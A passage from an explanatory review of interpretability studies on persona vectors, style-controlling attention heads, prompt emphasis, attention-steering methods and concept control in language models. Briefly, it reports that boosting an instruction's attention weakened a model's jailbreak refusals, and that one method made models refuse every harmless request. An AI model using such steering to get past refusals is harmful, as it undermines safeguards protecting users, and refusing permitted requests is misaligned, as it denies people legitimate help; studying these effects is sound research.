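The *persona effect*, the *task effect* and the *combined effect* are differences from the baseline:

$$\Delta_X = h_{XB} - h_{BB}, \qquad \Delta_Y = h_{BY} - h_{BB}, \qquad \Delta_{XY} = h_{XY} - h_{BB}.$$

The *interaction* is whatever the first two leave unexplained:

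$$\text{Inter} = \Delta_{XY} - \Delta_X - \Delta_Y.$$

If the interaction were zero, you could calculate the vector for Yoda's haiku as $h_{BB} + \Delta_X + \Delta_Y$ without giving the model that combination. Xu ran the full Yoda prompt, replaced the real vector with the calculated one at a single layer and position, and measured how much the model's predictions changed over the next ten tokens.

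The measure of change was *KL divergence*, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the next token $w$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w)\,\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}.$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and has no upper limit. Suppose $P$ is certain of the next token. If $Q$ gives that token a probability of 90%, the divergence is about 0.1, and if $Q$ gives it 5%, the divergence is about 3. Xu treats values below 0.1 as essentially no change.

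A first grid combined four personas (Warren Buffett, Karl Marx, Yoda and Maya Angelou) with three tasks, for 12 cells. A second combined eight personas, each described at some length, with six tasks, for 48 cells. Xu ran both grids on Gemma-2-2B-IT and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the smaller grid on Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct as well. For Gemma, the median divergences were:

| Grid and position | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 |
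|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cells, last token of the prompt | 0.0004 | 0.033 | 0.371 | 1.371 |
| 12 cells, first token of the answer | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.049 | – |
| 48 cells, last token of the prompt | – | 0.072 | 0.229 | 0.518 |
| 48 cells, first token of the answer | – | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.157 |

Around the start of the answer, then, the calculated vector is a good substitute in the early and middle layers and a worse one in later layers. Results were similar at the second token of the answer and in the Qwen models. The sum also points in roughly the same direction as the true combined effect. In the larger grid, their cosine similarity at layer 14 and the last token of the prompt was 0.82, where 1 means the same direction. The persona and task effects had a similarity of only 0.17 to each other, so the match isn't merely a result of all the vectors pointing the same way.

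The tiny divergences in the early layers are weaker evidence than they seem, because Xu changed only one vector and left the rest of the prompt, including the persona, in place. If later layers can still retrieve the persona from the prompt, an early vector at the last position could be quite wrong without increasing the divergence much. A useful control would have been to insert the vector for the wrong persona and measure the divergence again.

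### Why the persona text has to stay in the prompt

A second test by Xu came closer to such a control. It paired each of the eight longer personas with three review tasks, for 24 combinations. Xu checked the first 80 tokens of Gemma's answer for words typical of the persona, such as "redundancy" for the engineer and "symptoms" for the doctor. Xu made each change to the vector at layer 14, at the last token of the prompt.

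| Condition | Answers with at least one telltale word |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, nothing changed | 16 of 24 (66.7%) |
| Calculated vector inserted | 14 of 24 (58.3%) |
| Persona effect subtracted | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| Persona text left out of the prompt | 1 of 24 (4.2%) |

Xu takes the second row to confirm that the calculated vector preserves the persona. But subtracting the persona effect preserved it just as well, so this test can't be used to distinguish a good substitute from a bad one. It does show that the model doesn't depend on that single vector for its persona, since the persona survived when the text was still in the prompt and nearly disappeared when the text was gone.

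The reverse experiment also failed. Xu replaced the persona description with "a thoughtful person", inserted the calculated vector, and checked whether the model's predictions moved toward those under the full persona prompt. The median divergence was 3.05 with no insertion and 2.84 with the calculated vector. Inserting the calculated vectors at three to nine layers at once gave values between 2.81 and 3.04. Even the real vector, copied from a run with the full prompt, lowered the divergence only to 2.64, about 13% of the way to zero. A single position therefore doesn't hold enough of the persona, and errors in the addition can't be the main problem.

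Xu concludes that the model keeps attending back to the persona text as it writes. This is probably right, though the experiments don't measure attention directly. The task text follows the persona in the prompt, so it may carry some information about the persona that the answer could also draw on. Blocking attention to the persona words alone would separate the two routes. Either way, the result fits Heyman and Vandeputte's finding that a prompt's effect is uneven across tokens.

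### Heads that control tone and character

If the model keeps drawing on the prompt as it answers, some attention heads must be bringing in that information. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that control character traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used system prompts to ask for one of six traits (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate or a defeatist "loser") or its opposite. For each trait, they averaged the model's activity over its responses to each set of prompts and took the difference between the two averages.

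The direction of this difference changed gradually through the early layers, sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen and 14 in Llama), and hardly at all from then on. Within that layer, the same three heads, which Izawa and colleagues call *style modulation heads*, contributed most to nearly every trait. The main exception was hallucination in Qwen, where the most effective heads were in layer 19.

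They then kept the trait prompts in place and silenced the strongest heads in Qwen, working through layers 20, 15 and 19. Trait scores from a judge model fell sharply, while silencing random heads caused no such drop. MMLU accuracy and text coherence held steady, so the model had mostly lost the character but could still answer questions. Because the test involved heads in three layers, their claim that only three heads govern personas is slightly oversimplified.

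Adding a steering vector to the same heads worked well. Steering only these heads pushed Qwen to an average humour score of 60.7 while keeping its coherence score at 80 or above, compared with 17.8 when Izawa and colleagues steered the residual stream after the feed-forward block under the same coherence limit. They think the residual stream mixes the trait with a lot of unrelated information, so steering it disturbs more than the trait.

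The pattern was less neat in two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had style modulation heads in several layers and no single clear turning point. Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models may spread such functions more widely, but both models also differ in design from the first two, so size may not be the reason.

### Style or facts?

The silencing experiment suggests that tone and factual recall are partly separate inside a model. But most of the six traits are manners of speaking, and Izawa and colleagues tested no professions. A prompt like "You are an oceanographer" also calls for particular subject matter, which may depend on other heads. Hallucination, the trait most related to facts, was again the exception when the researchers steered the residual stream. MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for the other five traits, but by more for hallucination. Those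 five traits' scores stayed steady even when the steering was strong enough to reduce the model's text to nonsense, so a steady score is weak evidence that a longer answer would contain the same facts.

Identities that require specific knowledge seem harder to reduce to a vector. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, adding a vector to Llama 3.1 8B worked slightly better than a prompt for personality traits, scoring 90.8 against 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, the vector scored 51.4 and the prompt 89.1. This is probably because the model can reuse a name in the prompt as a cue whenever it needs another biographical detail, whereas an averaged vector conveys only a general impression. Naming a person can therefore bring up facts about that person, but it doesn't follow that answering as Marie Curie would improve the model's recall of chemistry.

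In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested expert-identity prompts on knowledge questions. At each layer, they converted the vector at the last token into a provisional prediction of the next word and measured how uncertain that prediction was. In Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the expert prompt barely changed this uncertainty in the first 16 layers. Between layers 20 and 35, the uncertainty swung widely in the two smaller models but stayed close to the baseline in the largest. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the swings to the smaller models' poor grasp of the persona and its field of knowledge.

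In a comparison of three subjects in the 8-billion-parameter model, the expert prompt shifted internal activity noticeably for the subject where accuracy rose most and the one where it fell most, but hardly at all for a subject where accuracy stayed the same. These are correlations, and not very surprising ones, since answers that don't change will often come from activity that doesn't change much. A shift in the later layers could mean that the model is retrieving different facts, or that it is assigning more or less confidence to the same ones.

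None of these studies directly shows an identity prompt changing which facts a model retrieves. Poonia and Jain come closest because they scored right and wrong answers, but a changed answer on a multiple-choice test might reflect a shift in preference between two options rather than a newly recalled fact. Xu's telltale words are no better evidence of recall, since some were already in the prompt. For example, "single point of failure" counted as a sign of the engineer, and the engineer's description mentioned avoiding single points of failure.

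A better test would adapt the comparison between the Colosseum's city and its country. Researchers could ask about the tides under the oceanographer and carpenter identities, find a fact that only the oceanographer's answers tend to include, and copy activity between the runs. If copying some components' activity added the fact without the technical tone, and copying others' added the tone without the fact, that would be good evidence that the identity affects retrieval as well as style.

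The models would also need to be larger. Poonia and Jain, and Xu, worked with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Poonia and Jain's model answered only about half of the MMLU questions correctly under any of the identities in the table above, which leaves little knowledge for an identity to draw out. The layers and heads involved will probably differ in larger models, but as long as those models use the same kind of attention, an identity at the top of the prompt can still affect the answer only through attention.

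## Does emphasising part of a prompt change the answer?

If an identity prompt can affect an answer only through attention, it should have more influence when the model attends to it more. Any user can increase that attention by changing the wording, for example by putting the important words in capital letters, and someone with access to the model's internals can change the attention weights directly, which is called *attention steering*. Both methods move attention, but it is less clear that this helps a model use what it knows.

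### How a head divides its attention

At every position, an attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a *query* $q$, a *key* $k$ and a *value* $v$. To decide what to carry to position $i$, the head compares the query there with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$. It then adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j.$$

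Here $d$ is the dimension of the query vector, $s_{ij}$ is the score, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $o_i$ is the head's output. The weights add up to 1, so a head can give more attention to one token only by giving less to others.

Suppose the tokens of an instruction together hold a share $\psi$ of a head's attention, and someone adds a number $B$, the *bias*, to each of their scores. This multiplies each of their exponentials by $e^B$, and the new share is

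$$\psi' = \frac{\psi e^B}{\psi e^B + 1 - \psi}.$$

An instruction that starts with 10% of the attention gets 45% with a bias of 2 and 86% with a bias of 4. The share left for the rest of the prompt falls from 90% to 55% and then to 14%. The words of the question keep the same weights relative to one another, but with a bias of 4 each has less than a sixth of its original weight.

This calculation covers one head in one layer. Changing that head's output changes the vectors that later layers take as input, so no simple formula gives the effect on the answer.

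Rewording a prompt changes its tokens, and with them the keys and values. Adding an attention bias changes how much weight a head gives each token, but not the values the head reads in that layer.

### Capital letters

Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, changed only the case of letters in a prompt and measured the effect on attention and accuracy. They tested nine language models and four models that also read images. Their 15 schemes included putting the whole text in capitals, putting only a target phrase in capitals, and writing the target in alternating case ("tHe MoOn"). Some schemes put the target in lower case and everything else in capitals.

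They measured the share of attention that went to the target in the final layer, before the model wrote anything. The table shows results for five of the models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, with the rest of the text in lower case. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the target's share of attention.

| Model | Original text | Target in capitals | Target in alternating case |
|---|---|---|---|
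| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% (1.7%) | 44.4% (2.2%) | 21.1% (2.7%) |
| Mistral 7B | 29.8% (2.0%) | 45.1% (3.7%) | 22.0% (3.5%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.1% (3.7%) | 41.7% (5.0%) | 32.6% (5.9%) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.7% (3.6%) | 61.8% (4.6%) | 52.9% (5.3%) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.5% (1.2%) | 17.0% (1.3%) | 17.2% (1.9%) |

Both styles drew attention to the target in all five models. Capitals also raised accuracy in all five, but alternating case lowered it in three and left it nearly the same or higher in the other two. The contrast was largest for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The model's accuracy rose from 73% to 84% with the target in capitals and fell to 42% in alternating case, even though alternating case drew more attention.

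The gains from capitals are hard to interpret because the target was the correct answer. Dillitzer and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that errors in picking the target wouldn't confuse the results. But in multiple-choice questions, only the correct option was in capitals, so a model could do better by picking the option that stood out, without using any more of its knowledge about the subject. None of the 15 schemes put a single wrong option in capitals, which would have been a useful control. A sharp fall in accuracy under that scheme would probably have meant that the capitals were working as a hint.

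Capitals made much less difference in reading comprehension, where the answer was a phrase in a passage. Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score, which measures overlap with the expected answer, rose from 63.2 to 64.0.

Alternating case also marked the correct answer, so its harm needs a different explanation. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that the odd spelling takes so much attention that the model attends too little to the surrounding text. That may be part of it, but alternating case also breaks words into unfamiliar tokens, which changes the model's input. At layer 24, they found that the cosine similarity between the model's internal activity on the altered text and on the original was 0.50 for capitals and 0.34 for alternating case. The model may have attended to the right option but failed to recognise the words in it.

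A programming test gives another reason to doubt that attention explains the changes in accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B solved 11.9% of the problems with the original text and 17.0% with the target in capitals, while the target's share of attention rose by about 0.26 percentage points. Putting the whole prompt in lower case also raised the success rate to 17.0% but left attention to the target almost unchanged.

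Dillitzer and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5 7B which word of a sentence had received its "primary focus". It named the target word in 12.6% of sentences with normal casing and in 93.0% when that word was in capitals. The model could therefore tell which word was emphasised, but this is weak evidence that it can report on its own attention, because anyone reading the sentence would also name the capitalised word.

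#### Reasoning models

The two text-only reasoning models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B, seemed almost unaffected by emphasis. The target's share of attention rose by at most 0.23 percentage points on average, and accuracy hardly changed. Dillitzer and colleagues propose that reasoning before answering filters out superficial features such as capitals.

The results don't support that conclusion very well. On the original MMLU-Pro text, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 3.7% and gpt-oss-20B scored 0.3%. The questions have up to ten options, so random guessing should score about 10%. Something probably went wrong in collecting or marking the answers, and scores that start near zero can't fall much further.

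The attention shift in Qwen3-4B-Thinking also looks small partly because the target started with so little attention. On ARC-Challenge, alternating case raised the target's share of attention by roughly two thirds in both models, from 0.6% to 1.0% in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 6.1% to 10.4% in Qwen2.5 7B. A reasoning model may well be harder to distract with capitals, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

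In the models that read images, non-standard casing in the written description mainly shifted attention from the image to the text. Emphasising a word may therefore reduce a model's attention to evidence it needs.

### Editing the scores directly

Attention steering avoids some of these problems because it leaves the prompt's text unchanged. Three methods add numbers to the attention scores before the head turns them into weights.

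PASTA, short for Post-hoc Attention Steering, lowers the scores of everything outside the chosen text. It does this only in selected heads, which researchers find by testing heads on example tasks in advance. For each token $j$ outside the instruction,

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \ln \alpha, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

Lowering all the other scores by some amount has the same effect as raising the instruction's scores by that amount, since only differences between scores matter. The usual setting, $\alpha = 0.01$, is equivalent to a bias of about 4.6.

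SpotLight, which Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) introduced in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, acts in every head and adjusts the bias to the share that the instruction already has. If this share, $\psi_i$, is below a target, SpotLight raises the score of each token $j$ in the instruction:

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \ln \frac{\psi_{\text{target}}}{\psi_i}.$$

If the share has already reached the target, SpotLight does nothing. Otherwise, the new share is $\psi_{\text{target}} / (\psi_{\text{target}} + 1 - \psi_i)$, which is never above the target and usually a little below it.

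Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) describe the simplest method, INSTABOOST, in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. It adds the same bias $B$ to the instruction's attention scores in every head and layer. They usually give its strength as the multiplier $M = e^B$ and tried values of $M$ from 1 to 20, so the largest bias was about 3.

The methods treat heads very differently, depending on how much attention the instruction had to begin with. The formulas give these shares:

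| Share before | PASTA, $\alpha = 0.01$ | SpotLight, target 40% | INSTABOOST, $M = 19$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 29% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 92% | 31% | 68% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% | 95% |

SpotLight makes its largest change in heads that gave the instruction almost no attention. Some of those heads probably had another function, such as processing the question. INSTABOOST leaves them mostly unchanged and increases attention to the instruction in heads that already attended to it. PASTA makes the largest changes, but only in heads that someone has selected.

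Spectral key editing, or SEKA (2026), edits the keys of the chosen tokens before the model computes any scores. Adding a vector $u$ to a token's key changes its score at position $i$ by $q_i \cdot u / \sqrt{d}$. The size of the boost therefore depends on the query, so a token can become more prominent at some positions than at others, whereas a constant bias gives the same boost everywhere. Editing keys can also be more practical than editing scores, because fast attention software often doesn't store the full table of scores.

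### Following instructions

SpotLight helps models follow explicit instructions. Venkateswaran and Contractor tested it on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using a target of 10%. One set of prompts contained instructions that a program could check, such as a minimum word count. The share of these prompts in which the model followed every instruction rose by 5 to 11 percentage points in all seven models. For Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 45% to 54%.

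Steering also helped in longer conversations, where earlier instructions tend to lose their influence. Over five turns, accuracy fell by 18.2% on average without SpotLight and by 9.3% with it. But steering did not improve results on constraints such as being helpful or supportive. Paying more attention to a word limit can help a model obey it, but being helpful depends on knowing what would help.

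Too much emphasis can make a model follow one instruction and neglect another. In one test, Venkateswaran and Contractor used a system prompt that told models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. With PASTA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless request.

Guardieiro and colleagues tested a wider range of behaviour. They ran 15 tasks, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Six asked the model to answer with a particular emotion, four to answer as if it were seeking power or wealth, and one to complete a toxic sentence politely. Two were factual tests. They compared INSTABOOST with the model given no instruction, the same instruction without steering, PASTA, SpotLight and five kinds of activation steering. The average success rates were:

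| Method | Emotion | Power and wealth | Toxicity | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 16.0% | 5.0% | 59.0% |
| Instruction only | 69.3% | 86.0% | 64.0% | 62.5% |
| Best activation steering | 52.7% | 58.5% | 48.0% | 59.0% |
| PASTA | 82.3% | 88.5% | 58.0% | 56.0% |
| SpotLight | 92.7% | 79.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| INSTABOOST | 88.0% | 92.5% | 62.0% | 62.5% |

The other two tasks were jailbreak tests. The plain instruction had no effect on the model's refusals, but boosting the same instruction weakened them considerably.

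Writing an instruction made most of the difference in the first three columns. Boosting the instruction helped further with emotion and, less so, with the power and wealth tasks. Izawa and colleagues found attention heads that control tone and character for targets of this kind, so it makes sense that extra attention would help.

Guardieiro and colleagues emphasise that INSTABOOST never did worse than the plain instruction by more than the margin of error. This is partly because they used practice examples to choose the strength of the boost for each task, and they could set the multiplier to 1, meaning no boost, if boosting didn't help. They tuned SpotLight too, but its lowest target was 10%, and PASTA used a fixed setting. The comparison therefore somewhat favours INSTABOOST.

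### Losing the question

Guardieiro and colleagues explain the benefits and risks of boosting with a simplified model in which an answer develops through competing rules. Suppose that $m$ rules from the instruction and $k$ rules from the rest of the text apply at some step. With a bias of $B$, the instruction's rules together get a share

$$\frac{m e^B}{m e^B + k}.$$

Text that conflicts with the instruction then has to push harder to override it, by a factor of

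$$\frac{m e^B + k}{m + k}.$$

If one instruction rule competes with nine others, a bias of 2 raises this factor to only about 1.6, although it multiplies the rule's own exponential by 7.4. The benefit also shrinks in long answers, because the text the model has already written also competes with the rule.

But some of the $k$ competing rules are useful. The user's question is outside the instruction, so boosting the instruction weakens the question along with any distractions. In a small network trained to apply logical rules, this lowered accuracy on ordinary problems only slightly, from 99.6% without a bias to 99.3% with a bias of 2.5.

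In a chat model, emphasis can harm the answer much more. Guardieiro and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to answer as if it felt sad, then asked how it would define art. With SpotLight set to a target of 20%, the model gave a gloomy answer about art. At 40%, it described how sad it was and gave no definition, so the judge model scored its answer 0 out of 2 for relevance. INSTABOOST kept a relevance score of 2 even at a multiplier of 19, though its fluency score fell from 2 to 1. The difference fits the earlier table, since SpotLight forces even the heads that were attending to the question to attend to the instruction.

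However, the judge scored relevance without considering whether an answer was right or complete, so an answer can lose a fact without losing points. Asked for the world's longest river, the model with the plain sadness instruction named the Nile and gave its length. In the sample with INSTABOOST, it wrote about a river carrying the tears of the past and hadn't named it when the text was cut off. This is a single example, but it shows how a stronger frame can leave less room for the information someone asked for.

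### More attention, more knowledge?

Emphasis can improve an answer's content only if the emphasised tokens gain attention and the values that attention heads read from them contain something useful. Later parts of the model must then use this information to produce better content, either by copying it from the prompt or by retrieving something from the weights.

The second condition follows from the attention formula. Let $\bar v_I$ be the average value of the instruction's tokens, weighted by the attention each receives, and let $\bar v_R$ be the same average for the rest of the text. If a constant bias raises the instruction's share from $\psi$ to $\psi'$, the head's output changes by

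$$\Delta o = (\psi' - \psi)(\bar v_I - \bar v_R).$$

The change in the output depends on both the extra attention and how the two averages differ. If the averages are similar, even a large shift in attention will barely change the output. If they differ only in tone, more attention will mostly change the tone. Some tokens attract a lot of attention without carrying much meaning, which is why Dillitzer and colleagues left special tokens out of their measurements.

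The third condition is harder to meet when the knowledge isn't in the prompt. An attention head can select only from the tokens already in the context, including those the model has written. It can therefore draw on a fact stored in the weights only indirectly, through the feed-forward blocks that process its output.

The factual tests in Guardieiro and colleagues' experiments bear on this directly:

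| Method | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 52% | 66% |
| Instruction only | 52% | 73% |
| INSTABOOST | 52% | 73% |
| SpotLight | 43% | 73% |
| PASTA | 46% | 66% |

On TriviaQA, which requires the model to recall an answer, the instruction to give the correct, factual answer made no difference, and boosting it didn't help. In this version of TruthfulQA, the model chose between a true answer and a plausible false one. The instruction may have helped a little there, but extra attention to it added nothing. The margins of error are around 9 or 10 percentage points, so the tests could have missed a small gain, and the apparent harm to TriviaQA scores from SpotLight and PASTA is also uncertain.

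The boost's failure is unsurprising, because an instruction to be correct contains no information about which answer is correct. The model was probably already answering as accurately as it could, and attending more strongly to the instruction doesn't give the feed-forward blocks a better cue for retrieving the fact.

Emphasis worked better when the facts were already in the prompt. Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on HotpotQA, where each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts needed to answer it. Emphasising those facts raised the share of exactly correct answers by 2 to 6 percentage points in all seven models. For Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 52% to 58%.

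This is evidence that attention can limit how well a model uses supplied information. But someone had to know which facts mattered before emphasising them, just as Dillitzer and colleagues had to know the correct option before capitalising it. A user who doesn't know the answer can highlight a source they trust, but can't reliably pick out the sentence that contains the answer.

An identity prompt falls between these two cases. "You are an oceanographer" adds no facts, but it names a field, so it could be a better retrieval cue than an instruction to be correct. None of the 15 tasks tested this, since the identities and moods boosted in them were all matters of behaviour or viewpoint. On the present evidence, boosting the oceanographer prompt would probably make the answer sound more like an oceanographer's. It might not add more oceanography, because a higher attention weight on the word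 "oceanographer" doesn't guarantee that the model will retrieve anything new.

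## Can a prompt make a model keep a chosen concept in mind?

A model "keeps a concept in mind", as the phrase is used here, if it continues to represent the concept, whether or not it experiences anything. Attention weights can't establish this, because they show where a model gathers information but not what it then represents. For example, if a question about the tides comes with the instruction "Keep the Moon in mind", attention heads at any later token can read from the word "Moon", but the residual stream at those tokens may not carry a representation of the Moon. Even if it does, the answer may not mention the Moon.

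A model can represent a concept strongly without attending more to the words for it. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told Llama 3.1 8B not to mention certain concepts, such as a white bear, and trained probes to detect them in the residual stream. When they averaged the activity over all tokens, the probes detected a forbidden concept almost as strongly as one that the prompt mentioned freely. But on average the model attended slightly less to the words for the forbidden concept, and only some heads attended more.

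### Thinking about aquariums

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether an instruction can make a model represent a concept that its output doesn't contain. The experiment, on nine Claude models, had four steps:

1. Make a vector for a word such as "aquariums", by recording the residual stream just before the model answers "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracting the average for the same request about other words.
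2. Ask the model to write out an unrelated sentence and nothing else, and to think about aquariums while it writes.
3. At each token of the sentence, measure the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the aquarium vector.
4. Repeat this with an instruction not to think about aquariums, and compare both results with the similarities to vectors for other unrelated words.

When told to think about the word, all the models represented it above this baseline and more strongly than when told not to. Most of them still represented it above baseline when told not to think about it. The difference between the two instructions' effects usually appeared in the second half of the layers. Within a sentence, the similarity rose sharply at some tokens, with no obvious pattern.

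In Claude Opus 4.1, the word's representation faded to baseline by the final layer, so it had little effect on what the model wrote. In the older Claude 3 models, it was still above baseline there, as if they were partly preparing to write the word. The older and less capable models also tended to have a larger gap between the "think" and "don't think" prompts, so a large gap isn't a sign of a better model.

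Lindsey also tried offering a reward with the prompt "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded." The results for Opus 4.1 were very similar to those for the direct instruction. The reward existed only in the text, so the model was responding to the wording of the prompt, not learning from an actual reward.

Statements such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" produced a much smaller gap or none, so the gap doesn't come merely from putting the word in a positive or negative phrase. Lindsey acknowledges that the gap might be a by-product of the model's tendency to write about the word, although the prompt told it to write only the sentence.

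In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026), Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated the test on 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. As a baseline, they added a prompt that asked only for the sentence and didn't name the concept. They measured the effect of "think about bread" as the rise above this baseline, divided by the baseline's standard deviation across sentences. The result was 14.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and only 0.8 for GPT-OSS 20B, a newer and more capable model. Most models could also adjust the strength of a concept on a scale from 1 to 4, and many could concentrate it in a chosen part of the sentence, but none could confine it to a chosen layer.

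In these models, "do not think about bread" brought the concept down to roughly the level it had when the prompt never mentioned it. This seems to contradict Lindsey, but part of the difference comes from the measurement. Lindsey used only the cosine similarity between the residual stream $r$ and the concept vector $v$, while Kowalski and colleagues used the projection,

$$\text{projection} = \lVert r \rVert \cos(r, v),$$

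which also depends on the length of $r$. In Gemma 3 27B, the cosine similarity for a forbidden concept did stay above baseline in the later layers, but the residual stream became shorter, which brought the projection back down. Most current models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer reads it, so the direction may matter more here. In that case the forbidden concept does leave a trace.

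### The Jacobian lens

The aquarium vector can only detect aquariums, so a researcher has to know what to look for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, a method that searches the model's whole vocabulary. It lists the words that the model's current activity would make it more likely to write, immediately or later, in an average context.

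To build the lens, they measured how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at every later one. They averaged this over a thousand passages:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $J_\ell$ is a matrix that converts activity at that layer into its average effect on the final layer. Applying the model's usual output step to $J_\ell h_{\ell,t}$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Because $J_\ell$ is an average, a word can rank highly even if the model is unlikely to write it in the current context. The basic lens can list only single-token words.

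Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top word in several layers was "orange". When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in some layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither number was in the prompt or the output. In the last few layers, the lens output changed to the rest of "crookedly".

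Over many trials, the chosen concept almost never appeared without an instruction. It appeared fairly often when the prompt asked for it, and sometimes, though less often, when the prompt told the model to ignore it. For the fruit and arithmetic tasks, a trial counted as a success if the concept reached the top of the list at any layer and any token. A single brief appearance was enough, so a success doesn't show that the model kept the concept in mind throughout the sentence.

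*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, adds that "damn" and "failure" often appear alongside a forbidden concept, as though the model had recognised its lapse. That is one possible reading, but the lens produces only lists of words, so it can't show what "damn" refers to.

### How much comes from naming the concept?

Any prompt that tells a model to think about citrus fruits also names them, and the name alone might be enough to activate the concept. If $R$ is the strength of the representation, the total effect has two parts:

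$$R_{\text{think}} - R_{\text{absent}} = (R_{\text{mention}} - R_{\text{absent}}) + (R_{\text{think}} - R_{\text{mention}}).$$

The first bracket is *priming*, the effect of naming the concept without asking the model to do anything, and only the second is the effect of the instruction.

Most of the effect in the fruit and arithmetic tasks came from priming. Gurnee and colleagues found that merely mentioning a concept put it at the top of the list in most trials, and that an instruction to focus on it added only a little. "Do not think about X" left the concept at about the same level as a bare mention. The prohibition itself doesn't seem to have strengthened the concept, whereas people who try not to think of a white bear find that they think of it more.

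Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant to the task worked better than forbidding it, and kept the concept well below the level produced by just mentioning it in every model tested. Someone who wants to keep a concept out of a model's processing would probably do best to avoid naming it or, if it has to be named, to call it irrelevant rather than forbid it.

Priming also complicates the probe results of Ramnauth and Scassellati. When they averaged over all tokens, the effect was strongest in layer 1, where the residual stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. The average seems to have included the prompt, so the probe may have been detecting the forbidden word itself. They also tried prompts that described the concept without naming it, and the probes still detected it. Repetition of the word can't explain that result, but a description such as "a large mammal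 living in arctic regions" also primes the concept of a polar bear.

But priming can't explain everything. In the test by Kowalski and colleagues, the prompts named the same concept and differed only in the requested intensity (1, 2, 3 or 4). The rank correlation between requested and measured intensity was above 0.9 in Llama 3.1 8B and at least ten other models. Gurnee and colleagues may have found a smaller effect because they counted only whether a concept reached the top of the list. If mentioning the concept has already put it there, an instruction can make it stronger without changing the count.

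### Control without a name

In human neurofeedback, people watch a live measurement of their brain activity and try to change it. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) adapted this for language models in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They asked a model to raise or lower a score calculated from its own activity on a sentence, and told it the new score after every turn. They used 42 scores, most of which measured patterns with no obvious name.

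Earlier work had produced conflicting results. Li and colleagues (2025) found that models could write sentences that moved such a score, but Aoki and colleagues (2026) objected that the models might just have learned from the examples which sentences scored well. When Aoki's team made the models repeat a fixed sentence, they found no reliable control of the score.

Baldelli and colleagues tested the objection by having one model write sentences for another. Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points after 20 turns, and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11, on a scale where nearly all ordinary sentences fall within a 100-point range. Both moved other models' scores by similar amounts. A model has no access to another model's activity, so these gains are not evidence that the models were using access to their own.

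The researchers then inserted the same sentence as the model's reply on every turn, so that only the model's internal processing could vary. They also ran the sessions with random scores to account for changes that had nothing to do with the feedback. After 30 turns, the gap between trying to raise the score and trying to lower it was 0.4 points in Gemma-4-31B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 1.8 in Qwen3.5-27B. The gap stayed within 0.2 points of zero in the other seven models. Explaining how the score was calculated didn't help the two Qwen models.

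These figures aren't on the same scale as the results for "think about bread", but the contrast suggests that models have much better control over concepts they can name. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues report that telling a model to imagine that some JavaScript code is Python mainly changes the part of its activity that the lens can read, not the rest of its representation of the code. If this is right, "Keep the Moon in mind" works largely because there is a word for the Moon, and a user who doesn't know which concept would help can't ask for it.

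### Does the concept affect the answer?

Copying tasks can't show that a concept changes the knowledge in a model's answer, because the correct output is the same sentence no matter what else the model represents. The best evidence that the concepts a model represents affect its answers comes from experiments in which researchers replaced one concept with another.

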